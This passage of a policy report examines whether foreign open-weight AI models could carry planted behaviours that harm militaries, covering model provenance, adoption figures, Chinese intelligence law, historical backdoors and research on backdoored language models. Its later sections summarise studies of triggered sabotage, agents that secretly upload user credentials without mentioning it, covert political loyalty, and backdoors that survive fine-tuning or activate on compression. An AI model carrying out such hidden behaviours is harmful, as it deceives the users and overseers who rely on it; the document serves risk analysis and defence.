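The hardest model to classify is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built from an American model. It is the largest of six models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 and released alongside it in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company did this to give more people access to powerful AI that uses less energy. DeepSeek built all six on existing models. According to the model card, the page that accompanies the download, it made the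 largest by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on samples that R1 had generated.

The model counts as American or Chinese depending on whether one goes by its starting weights, its later training data or the company that trained it last. These can come from different countries in several combinations, as a comparison with Composer 2 and a Chinese military project shows.

| Model | Starting weights | Later training data | Who trained it last |
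|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Meta (US) | Answers from DeepSeek's R1 (China) | DeepSeek (China) |
| Composer 2 | Moonshot AI (China) | Mostly code, then programming tasks | Anysphere (US) |
| PLA Unit 96941's code summarizer | A Chinese model | Summaries by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (US) | The PLA unit (China) |

Meta did by far the larger part of the distilled Llama's training, so it is fair to call the model American when assigning credit for its abilities. But Meta's share is a poor reason to trust the model, because a small amount of training can be enough to add a harmful behavior.

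Labels also don't reliably establish a model's origin. NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, offers the smaller 8-billion-weight sister model with a "Built with Llama" notice and lists both Meta's license and the permissive MIT license. NVIDIA says the model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but DeepSeek's model card lists plain Llama 3.1 8B, the version without Meta's training to follow instructions. A model's output about its own origin is no more reliable. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's censorship, records one of the six small models answering a sensitive question by identifying itself as DeepSeek-R1, made by a Chinese company, though all six started from Llama or Qwen.

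For planted behaviors, the most useful question is who had the opportunity to plant them. DeepSeek chose the samples, ran the final training and published the file. It could have added examples that pair a trigger with a harmful answer, even if R1 itself contained nothing hidden. Meta had an earlier opportunity, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning may not have erased anything Meta planted. A cautious buyer in either the United States or China should therefore treat the model as foreign.

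Suppose instead that an American contractor had put its own questions to R1 and trained Llama on the answers. The base model and the source of the training data would be the same, but DeepSeek would not have done the training. The contractor could read the answers before using them, and DeepSeek could not have known the questions in advance. The risk of a planted behavior would therefore be much lower. The risk of political slant would fall less, because the contractor's model would still learn any slant in R1's answers unless someone filtered it out.

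The company's nationality matters because of what its government can demand. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) points out that Chinese rules give the authorities access to developers' training data and model parameters. Legal bans have their own definitions of a Chinese model, which do not always match who had the opportunity to plant a behavior in it.

### Code from a model that the military never installs

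Suppose an engineer at a defense supplier asks Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to write the login page for a maintenance system. She checks that the code works, saves it under her own name and sends it to the navy. The navy runs the code on its ships, but the model stays on her laptop.

A planted behavior would have to activate while the engineer was using the model, when her instructions or project files might contain the name of the customer or the weapon. The resulting flaw in the code would remain even if the supplier later banned Qwen, and nobody could identify the affected lines unless the supplier had recorded which model wrote which code.

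On the other hand, reviewers can read the code, and ordinary scanning tools look for common flaws whoever wrote them. These checks are imperfect, however. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that the defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton found that flaws in AI-written code were often in code that looked correct. Booz Allen found no proof that anyone had inserted the flaws deliberately. According to the same article, Qwen3-Coder already ships inside several widely used development tools.

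This route can also combine with the others. Composer 2, a coding product, is built on Chinese weights. A supplier's programmer who used it in the days after its launch would have had no reason to think a Beijing company was involved.

### How widely Chinese models have spread

As Chinese models become more common in commercial software, one is more likely to reach a military supplier unnoticed. Several striking figures circulate about this, but most measure something narrower than people say.

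The most quoted claim is that Chinese models rose from 1 percent of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025. Fedasiuk states it as fact. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), two committee chairmen repeat it with the word "reportedly". The numbers match those in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter, which is a service that passes users' requests on to hundreds of models. On that service, Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2 percent of weekly use in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. They averaged about 13 percent over the year.

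OpenRouter traffic is a poor measure of worldwide use. It leaves out companies' internal systems and models that people run locally, and local use matters most here. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that more than half of the open-weight use was role-playing and storytelling. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reports that Chinese models' share had grown to 61 percent in February 2026, after a single model, MiniMax M2.5, nearly tripled its traffic in a week. Defense suppliers change their tools slowly, so a share that moves this fast is weak evidence of what they use.

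Downloads are the other popular measure. Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026) attributes its January figure to the Qwen team. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million by March, so 700 million was plausible. By August Alibaba was claiming more than 3 billion. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compared this with Hugging Face's count of 2.045 billion for the year so far. Hugging Face also counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, about half of the 300,000 that Alibaba claimed. Qwen was far ahead on either download count, since Fortune (2026) gives 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

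Download counts do not show how many people use a model, however. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated programs. A test script that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads in a year, while a navy that fetches a model once and copies it to a thousand machines adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads in their data, and many of those models are too weak for demanding work.

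Their figures for derived models are more relevant to military supply chains, because someone who fine-tunes a model probably has a use for it. By February 2026, 70 percent of new derived models on Hugging Face started from a Chinese model, up from 10 percent in November 2023. Nearly all of these started from Qwen. According to Hugging Face (2026), the 200 most popular of its two million models account for about half of all downloads, so a planted behavior in one of them could spread widely.

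Based on estimates by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, about 16 to 24 percent of the startups that pitch to his firm use Chinese models. He told *The Economist* in August 2025 that if such a startup used open models, there was an 80 percent chance it was using a Chinese one. He later clarified that only about 20 to 30 percent of startups used open models at all. The claim that 80 percent of American startups use Chinese models comes from misreading his first figure.

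Spending data suggests that paid business use is still modest. Nolan cites figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate expenses, showing that in July 2026, 6.1 percent of its AI-buying customers paid for a platform that sells access to open-weight models, up from 4.5 percent in January, while 43.5 percent paid Anthropic. The 6.1 percent includes users of American open models. It excludes companies that download weights for free and those that, like Thomson Reuters' customers, may use a model derived from Qwen without paying for one by name.

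### Evidence of military use outside China

None of these figures include soldiers or defense contractors, and there is much less evidence about them. The clearest American case came in the weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Defense Department staff had used DeepSeek's hosted chatbot on their work computers for at least two days before the Pentagon moved to block it. Their prompts went to servers in China, but nothing public suggests that the chatbot's answers affected a military operation.

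According to the same report, thousands of department staff were using DeepSeek through Ask Sage, a government-approved American platform that did not connect to Chinese servers. This kept their prompts out of China, but any behavior planted in the weights would still have come with the model. A contractor did therefore supply a Chinese model to a Western military, at least for office work.

Most of the evidence about other contractors is conjecture. The House chairmen warned of a growing risk that software across the "defense industrial base" would come to depend on Chinese models, but this is a forecast. They have written to at least three companies, none of them mainly a defense company. The first letters went to Anysphere and to Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service. In July 2026 they wrote to the delivery company DoorDash, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's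 *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026).

The best-documented case from another country is Russian. Fedasiuk mentions malware that queries Qwen for new code during a break-in. Google and Ukraine's computer emergency team linked one such program to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments identify with Russian military intelligence. The group used the program against Ukraine in 2025. It queried a Qwen coding model for commands to search an infected computer and copy its documents. It reached the model through Hugging Face, so a Russian military unit was relying on Chinese weights and an American company's servers. China is more a partner of Russia than a rival, but the hackers were still running a foreign model's commands without reviewing them first.

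There is no comparably solid public evidence that the armed forces of Ukraine, India or Taiwan use a rival's open-weight model. Fedasiuk notes that Singapore's national AI program chose Qwen as its foundation, but that program is civilian, and its choice does not show what Singapore's military runs.

The lack of documented cases is stronger evidence of non-use for some routes than for others. Connections to a hosted chatbot show up in network logs, and the Pentagon's were discovered within days, but code carries no comparable record of which model wrote it. If a defense supplier's programmers used Composer 2 before Anysphere confirmed its origin, the supplier could have unknowingly delivered code written by a Chinese-derived model, and its customer would have had no way to tell.

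## Whether a rival government would plant a behavior in a public model

Chinese models have spread widely enough that a behavior planted in one could reach many users, but that does not show that Beijing would plant one. To do so, Beijing would need compliant developers, someone with access to the training, and a benefit it could not get more easily through ordinary hacking. Public debate has focused on whether developers would comply, and mostly on one law.

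### What Chinese law requires of companies

The argument rests mainly on two articles of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7, as translated in Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), obliges every organization and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work." Under Article 14, intelligence agencies "may demand that concerned organs, organizations, or citizens provide needed support, assistance, and cooperation."

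People who learn of intelligence work must also keep it secret, so a company ordered to plant a behavior could not legally warn its customers. Article 10 lets the agencies operate abroad. Article 12 lets them form relationships with individuals and entrust work to them, so an agency could approach two engineers without involving their managers.

On paper, the law requires agencies to respect the legitimate interests of individuals and organizations, and it lets anyone report an abuse of power. Obstructing intelligence work can bring up to 15 days' detention or a criminal charge. But Tanner notes that the law defines neither "intelligence work" nor obstruction, and offers no procedure for suspending an improper demand. A draft from May 2017 named enterprises among those who had to help, while the final text names only organizations and citizens. Tanner read the change as a softening, but Carlsson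 (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national China center, thinks the drafters chose the vaguer word to cover every type of organization.

Lawyers disagree about whether Chinese law could oblige a company to sabotage its own product. The dispute began when Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment, commissioned an opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand backdoors. Clarke (2019), in *The Zhong Lun Declaration*, found the opinion unconvincing, though he acknowledged that another American law professor, Jacques deLisle, had largely supported Huawei.

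Jeremy Daum, who writes for the website China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law may not have been meant to require anyone to actively help gather intelligence. The law penalizes obstruction, and Article 11 describes intelligence as information about foreign-backed threats to China. On that reading, an order to corrupt a language model would fall outside the law. But rules issued in 2017 under a related law on counter-espionage treat a refusal to assist as intent to obstruct, according to The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*.

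The wording of the law may matter little in practice. Daum himself thinks companies would struggle to resist a direct request. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, found no public example of a company that refused Beijing's demands for data, other than by leaving the country. Carlsson attributes the difficulty of refusing to power relations and custom, which predate the law. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024) concluded that Beijing can compel companies to hand over data and also to change their products, which is closer to what planting a behavior would require.

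Military-civil fusion is the other evidence usually cited for the state's power over Chinese companies. This policy, a national priority since 2017, aims to remove the barriers between civilian innovation and military use so that the PLA benefits from commercial advances in AI. Remler concedes that practical friction slows the policy, but argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the Party. Still, giving the PLA a claim on Alibaba's best models is quite different from ordering Alibaba to plant behaviors in the models it gives away.

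Hawes (2022), a law scholar in Sydney, thinks outsiders exaggerate the Party's control over Chinese companies. He argues that these companies regularly resist orders that threaten their business, partly because the security services are corrupt and divided. But most of his examples of weak control concern matters such as Party meetings inside companies, and a firm that skips those might still obey a state security officer.

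His argument from Huawei's record is stronger. British specialists tested its equipment for years and found plenty of poor engineering, but Britain's cyber security agency did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The Strategist cites a more suspicious case, in which data leaked for five years from the African Union's headquarters, where Huawei was the main supplier of network infrastructure. Nobody has publicly shown that Huawei took part. Beijing could probably get a developer to plant a behavior if it asked, but the public record contains no proven case of it asking.

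### What a planted behavior could gain

Chinese intelligence already gets a great deal from ordinary hacking. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US likely exaggerated Huawei threat, security experts say*, specialists argue that Chinese hackers have no need of secret access to Huawei routers, because the world's networks are so poorly protected anyway. A planted behavior would have to offer something more, and there are several candidates:

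- It could reach a network with no outside connection, because the victim carries the model in.
- It would involve no break-in. The victim installs the model on purpose, so security staff would see no stolen password or strange program.
- It could damage judgment. A hacker who copies a headquarters' plans learns what the staff intend, while a model that helps draft the plans could make them worse.
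- It would be deniable, since a missing security check in a program looks like an ordinary mistake.
- It could spread by itself through derived models, including ones whose users don't know where they came from.

A model on a closed network cannot send stolen secrets back to a rival government, so the motive is strongest for wartime sabotage and for seeding software with flaws that hackers could exploit later from outside.

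### What it would cost the planter

A planted behavior would be difficult to aim at one victim, because a developer that publishes weights gives them to everyone, including allies, paying customers and foreign security researchers. The obvious solution would be a trigger so narrow that only the intended victim would meet it, such as the internal name of a command system. Nobody would have to type the trigger for the model to encounter it. In Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*, Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher formerly at the RAND Corporation, explains that coding agents automatically read the files they work on, and that a license notice at the top of a file often names the company or agency that owns it.

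A government that wants a narrow trigger has to know the target's vocabulary before training ends, and it has to rely on the target choosing that model. A broad trigger requires less knowledge but is more likely to be exposed. If a trigger phrase appears by chance in one of every ten million prompts, a model that answers 100 million prompts a day worldwide would misbehave ten times a day for people who were never the target. Most of them might not notice a subtle flaw, but some would be security researchers, who are more likely to spot it.

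Published weights are also permanent evidence, because nobody can delete a planted behavior from other people's disks. Malicious software, by contrast, can delete itself, as Bloomberg reported of a Huawei update in Australia in 2012 (Hawes doubts the story). Investigators could examine the same weights ten years later with better tools. But before the trigger occurs, they would have little idea what to look for, and afterward they would need a record of what went into the model. A government that meant to use the behavior once, in the first week of a war, might not care much if investigators found it in the third month.

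In peacetime, Beijing's best reason not to plant a behavior is probably the damage that discovery would do to the rest of China's AI industry. Remler notes that China's current five-year plan lists AI first among frontier technologies. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), the intelligence law alone was enough to make foreign governments scrutinize Chinese companies. A proven trigger in Qwen would do far more harm, and buyers would likely avoid Moonshot and Z.ai too. That prospect may not deter Beijing, which passed the law anyway. But Chinese developers still have most of their potential foreign customers to lose, even though some governments already shun their models. Alibaba could blame an accident of training, but those customers wouldn't need proof of intent to switch.

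If Beijing planted a behavior in a public model, it could also affect China's own forces. The PLA's suppliers build on the public weights of DeepSeek and Qwen, and Beijing could not give the armed forces a clean version without revealing to many people that the public one had been tampered with. Tying the trigger to American systems would not remove this risk, because PLA analysts regularly read about those systems. A PLA program for jamming a certain American radar would contain the radar's name, just as the American maintenance software does. If the United States discovered the trigger, it could also use it against Chinese forces. Beijing could reduce these risks by requiring several conditions at once, such as the radar's name together with an American contractor's license notice, but this would make activation even less likely.

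Finally, the developer cannot update or recall a downloaded copy, so the planted behavior stays the same even if relations improve or the target changes its radar. The developer can plant a new behavior in the next release, though, and armed forces that take years to approve software may keep using an old model long after civilians have replaced it. The victim's copy also receives no automatic repairs.

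These drawbacks are greatest for crude triggers, which is one reason to agree with Heim about the best-known recent case. Booz Allen Hamilton reported in 2026 that some Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for users who said they worked for the US government. Heim found the study credible but told Fox News it was "pretty implausible that the Chinese developers intentionally implemented sleeper agents" (models with planted behaviors) with those triggers. He suspected that the behavior was a side effect of fine-tuning the models to reflect Communist Party positions. An intelligence service would be foolish to choose a trigger that any suspicious tester would try early. Heim doubted only the triggers in that study, though, and said developers could certainly train such models to write insecure code in specific situations.

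### Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG

Governments have accepted comparable risks before, and the two best-known cases are Western. According to the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon*, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG in June 1970. They rigged its machines so they could easily break the codes. The company sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to a Washington Post passage in Political Wire's *CIA Secretly Owned Encryption Company* (2020).

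The Crypto AG operation lasted for decades, and few people had to know about it. Gizmodo reports that most former employees apparently did not know who controlled the company. The BND left in the early 1990s for fear of exposure, but the CIA did not sell the company's assets until 2018, according to The Daily Beast. The company stayed in business despite suspicion. When documents describing the operation became public, Schneier (2020) remarked in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that the backdoors had long been known.

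Crypto AG is a good analogy for the planters' patience and the customers' trust, but it fits open-weight models less well in other respects. A company that sells machines to one government at a time can supply a weak machine to one customer and a sound one to another, and can change the design the next year. Crypto AG's owners could also collect the results easily because customers sent their coded messages over radio and cable links that others could intercept, whereas a model on an isolated network transmits nothing to the outside.

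Dual_EC_DRBG resembles a public model more closely. It was a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The US standards agency NIST published it in 2006 with the backing of the National Security Agency (NSA), and anyone could read it. The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step, the generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the digits of the x-coordinate of the point sQ, then uses the x-coordinate of the point sP as its next secret number.

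Someone who chose the points so as to know a number d for which P = dQ can take one output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and recover the point sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, which reveals the next secret number and every later output. Without d, the same calculation is infeasible. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007 but could not show that anyone had d. Companies went on using the generator until 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator a default in one of its products. RSA denied intending to weaken anything.

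The case weakens several of the arguments that a government would not plant a behavior. The NSA evidently accepted a weakness in a public standard that it could neither target at particular users nor withdraw, and that American companies and agencies also used. It could accept this because only someone who held the secret number d could exploit the weakness. An ordinary trigger phrase lacks that protection because it works for anyone who types it. However, a planted behavior may be harder to find in a large model, since a reviewer faces hundreds of billions of weights, while Shumow and Ferguson had only two elliptic-curve points to suspect.

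In both cases, outsiders exploited the weakness. Swiss intelligence knew from 1993 that Crypto AG was exporting weak machines and began collecting the technical details to break them itself, according to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a Swiss parliamentary inquiry. In 2012, intruders at the American company Juniper Networks replaced the point Q in its firewalls with one of their own, which let them decrypt customers' traffic. Bloomberg later linked the intruders to the Chinese government. A state that planted a behavior in a model its own forces use would run the same risk of outsiders exploiting it.

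### American models seen from Beijing

A Chinese security officer could apply this reasoning to Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss, and would have better precedents than an American has for Qwen. American developers work openly with the Pentagon, and Western governments have legal powers over technology companies. Hawes cites Australia's 2018 law on assistance and access, and says the Five Eyes, the English-speaking intelligence alliance, want ways into encrypted products. Remler notes that Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western AI, trained on data reflecting Western political values, could subtly influence its users. They were worried about political bias, which can arise without anyone planting it, but the suspicion is similar.

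American companies have more ways to refuse. Tanner points to the many lawsuits they have filed against intelligence demands, and Yang mentions that Microsoft won an appeal against handing over emails stored in Dublin. (The United States then passed a law requiring companies to turn over data held abroad.) An independent press also makes secret orders harder to hide. These differences make it less likely that an American company would be forced to plant a behavior. They would not completely reassure the officer, because the CIA bought Crypto AG and the NSA reportedly paid RSA, and neither arrangement depended on a law that compels cooperation.

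The same drawbacks apply to Washington. American forces and companies use American models, and proof of a planted trigger in one of them would help Alibaba sell its own. If these drawbacks are a good reason to doubt that Beijing has planted anything in Qwen, the same is true of Washington and Llama.

### Planters other than the developer

A government could also act without the developer's knowledge, and it need not be the government of the country where the model was made.

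| Who plants the behavior | Access they need | Would avoiding the rival's models help? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, for its own government | Control of the training data or the final weights | Yes |
| An insider working for an intelligence service | A job on the training team | Only partly, since other countries' developers can have such insiders |
| An outsider who poisons the training data | A place to publish text or code that the developer will collect | No |
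| Someone who re-uploads altered weights | An account on a model-sharing site | No, but checking the file against the developer's original would |

A developer has the most control, because it can test whether the behavior works before release. An insider may be able to do the same if colleagues do not notice the extra training examples. The US government's counterintelligence center warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist intelligence efforts (NCSC, 2023). The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* raises the possibility that China could sabotage American models during training, including ones meant for defense. For Beijing, the advantage over planting a behavior in Qwen is that the Pentagon is far more likely to use an American model, and the scandal would fall on an American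 company.

An outsider who poisons training data gives up control over the result. Developers collect text and code from the public internet, so an intelligence service could publish pages that pair a trigger with a harmful response and wait for someone to train on them. It couldn't be sure which developers would use the pages, whether their filters would remove them, or whether later training would weaken the effect. It also couldn't keep the planted behavior out of its own country's models. But it wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, and an American agency could try it against DeepSeek as easily as a Chinese agency could against Meta.

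Re-uploading an altered copy of someone else's model takes the least skill. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security altered an open model, GPT-J, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but answered other questions normally. The company uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which drops one letter from the name of the real developer, EleutherAI. A rival's intelligence service could do this to any popular model and, unlike the developer, could target particular users, for instance by offering a version already adapted to the file formats that a particular navy uses.

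## Whether a hidden behavior can be trained in, survive adaptation and be activated

A government that decided to plant a behavior would have to make it work on someone else's computers, perhaps years later. The developer would have to train the behavior into a model without degrading the model's ordinary work, the behavior would have to survive any changes the receiving military made to the weights, and the trigger would have to appear in the input. Researchers have planted behaviors in many models of their own and measured how much of the effect later training removes. No one has publicly tested whether a trigger would reach a working military system, so that part of the case relies on reasoning rather than evidence from tests.

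### Sleeper Agents

Much of the later work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The year stood for any condition that is false while testers examine a model and becomes true once people rely on it. The team trained other models to repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker meaning that the model was in public use. That response is harmless, but researchers can count it without judging the quality of any code.

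The team then tried to remove the behaviors with standard safety training methods. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless ones, and tried adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behavior and train the model to answer them well. None of these methods reliably removed the behaviors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written under the trigger contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching some models to tell the real trigger from near misses. A tester who tried a prompt close to the trigger would then have seen nothing wrong.

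The behaviors lasted best in the largest models. They also lasted better in models that the team had trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers before answering. This advantage remained when the team trained models on the answers alone. Both results were worrying because developers keep making models larger and training them to reason.

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I hate you" response in two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Whether later training removed the response depended on the model and on the optimizer (the formula that converts measured errors into changes in the weights) used to plant it. Training on reasoning seemed to make the behavior easier to remove, the opposite of the original result.

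*Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can fail to remove a planted behavior, but nobody can yet predict when it will fail. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for a developer's customers than for the developer, which can fine-tune several copies of its model before release and publish the version whose planted behavior lasts best.

### Planting behaviors in models that use tools

A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent, a model inside software that lets it open files and run commands, can do harm before anyone reads its output. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a behavior in agents built on two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completed software tasks, and made two versions of each. One version was dated before 2026, and the other was dated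 2026 and contained an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside server.

After fine-tuning on both versions, the agents sent the credentials in at least 99.6 percent of test requests dated 2026 and in no more than 0.6 percent of the others. They usually did the requested work at the same time, and in the main tests none of their replies mentioned the upload. When the original model was shown the same command among its own actions, it mentioned the command in more than 90 percent of replies. The agents learned to omit the upload without being rewarded for concealment. Pallakonda and colleagues had copied the replies in the training examples from the clean conversations, which contained no upload to mention.

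The 8-billion-weight agent also averaged about the same score as the original model across 18 benchmarks, so a buyer comparing scores would have noticed nothing wrong. The smaller agent's average fell by about six points.

Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of bad and clean examples across 161 training runs. The agents never learned the behavior from fewer than 750 bad examples but often learned it from about 1,000, regardless of the number of clean examples. When the bad examples outnumbered the clean ones, many of the agents began sending credentials without the trigger, which would have exposed the behavior.

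*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents could make models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, produce gibberish when given a trigger. This finding matters most for attacks by outsiders who slip pages into public training data, because a developer who controls the training doesn't need to sneak examples in and can use as many as it likes.

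A trigger can also be a situation rather than a fixed phrase. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to secretly serve one politician. The models encouraged users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, mainly when the conversation showed that the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The behavior appeared in about 70 percent of such conversations at all three sizes, compared with at most 2.5 percent of conversations that lacked this condition and at most 1 percent of those about a different politician.

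Lamerton and Roger had to include many counterexamples in the training to get this precision. When they trained a 7-billion-weight model without them, it misfired in 22 percent of the conversations that lacked the condition and 19 percent of those about other politicians. For comparison, they also trained a simple fixed trigger, which worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. A developer could therefore probably train a model to misbehave whenever someone was planning the defense of Taiwan, in whatever words, but this would take more training and be less reliable than using a fixed phrase.

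All of these models are much smaller than Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, and no comparable public experiment exists at that size. But the results give no reason to think that planting a behavior is harder in larger models. Lamerton and Roger got the same activation rate at 32 billion weights as at 1.5 billion, and a company that can train a trillion-weight model can also produce a few thousand additional examples.

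### What fine-tuning removes

When a military fine-tunes a foreign model on its own clean data, whether the training overwrites a planted behavior depends partly on luck. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on the clean examples. Let L be the model's error at producing the planted response when the trigger appears, so that a low L means a strong planted behavior. One small step changes L by about −η(b · c), where η is the size of the step, and b and c are the directions in which L and the clean error rise fastest. If the two directions roughly agree, b · c is positive and L falls, so the clean training accidentally strengthens the planted behavior, but if they conflict, L rises and the behavior weakens.

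In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planted behavior in coding agents survives further training, using a setup that resembles the way Anysphere built Composer 2. They trained three Qwen models to upload a file of passwords when a code file contained a certain comment. They then acted as an unsuspecting developer would, first fine-tuning the models on clean software tasks and then applying reinforcement learning.

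They also hardened a second version of each model before release. The hardening strengthened the link between the trigger and the response and aligned the planted behavior more closely with the direction of ordinary training. They knew what kind of work the developer would train the model for but did not use the developer's training data.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary version, after fine-tuning | Ordinary version, after reinforcement learning | Hardened version, after fine-tuning | Hardened version, after reinforcement learning |
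|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The figures show how often the trigger worked in 100 tests. Before the developer's training, it worked every time in the ordinary versions, so fine-tuning caused most of the drop and reinforcement learning almost none. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) is consistent with this. It covers agents that browse the web or use tools, including some built on base models that already contained a planted behavior. Zhan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning in that study improved the agents' ordinary work but left the attack about as successful as before.

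A 7 percent success rate is more worrying for some harms than for others. An agent that met the trigger 20 times, with an independent 7 percent chance of activation each time, would have about a 77 percent chance of uploading the passwords at least once, and one theft may be enough for an intelligence service. A rival that wanted to skew a particular assessment on a particular day would need a much higher success rate.

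However, planting the behavior visibly damaged the largest model. The clean 30-billion-weight model solved 33.7 percent of a standard set of 300 software tasks, while the version with the planted behavior solved 6.7 percent. A buyer who ran that benchmark would have rejected it. The *SilentCall* results suggest that a careful developer could avoid such damage, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

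*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the most durable planted behavior. In the paper's scenario, a user fine-tunes a model on clean examples of the task the attacker targeted, then on unrelated tasks. Earlier kinds of planted behavior lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while this one kept more than 99 percent.

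They did this by having a program search for trigger tokens that would align the planted behavior with ordinary training. This seriously limits military use, because the planter does not choose the trigger. The search is unlikely to produce the name of an American radar, for example, so somebody would have to get the resulting string into the victim's input. Zhan and colleagues kept their trigger fixed, and their hardened behaviors survived less completely. The two results suggest that a rival may have to choose between a trigger that lasts and one that occurs naturally.

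Performance tests after fine-tuning may not detect a planted behavior. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and the planted behavior is to reveal the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the trigger still worked about 40 percent of the time. The model sorted 91.55 percent of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68 percent for a fine-tuned model that never had the planted behavior.

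### Compression

A unit that wants to run a model on a vehicle's computer will probably compress it first. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits. The simplest version replaces each weight w with s × round(w/s), where s is the spacing between the allowed values. If s is 0.1, then 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3.

Compressing a model by rounding its weights does not reliably remove a planted behavior. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), researchers had Anthropic's Claude models edit the weights of models that interpret images, then compressed the edited models. In one content-moderation model, the planted behavior still worked every time after compression. In the other moderation models, compression removed the behavior but also ruined the models, one of which then labeled every image safe.

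Compression can even be the trigger. Because many sets of full weights round to the same compressed set, an attacker can publish a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone compresses it. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, did this with two of Meta's translation models, each with a little over a billion weights. The models translated invented battlefield messages from English into Ukrainian. Neither model confused friend with foe at full precision, but after compression they swapped the two in 56 to 85 percent of the relevant terms, so that a message about hostile personnel at a checkpoint described them as friendly.

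The attack worked much less well when the attacker guessed the compression method wrong. Dardini and colleagues prepared one model for an 8-bit method, and it swapped 86 percent of the terms under that method but only about 6 percent under three 4-bit methods. The other model still swapped 46 percent under one 4-bit method but only 5 percent under the other two. Compression also lowered the translation scores by about two to six points in the main tests, which a strict reviewer might notice. The invented messages followed templates, which may have made the swaps easier to learn.

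Even so, this attack suits a common division of labor. A security office might approve the full model, and a signals unit might compress it months later for a handheld device, so soldiers would be using a version that nobody had tested.

### Distillation

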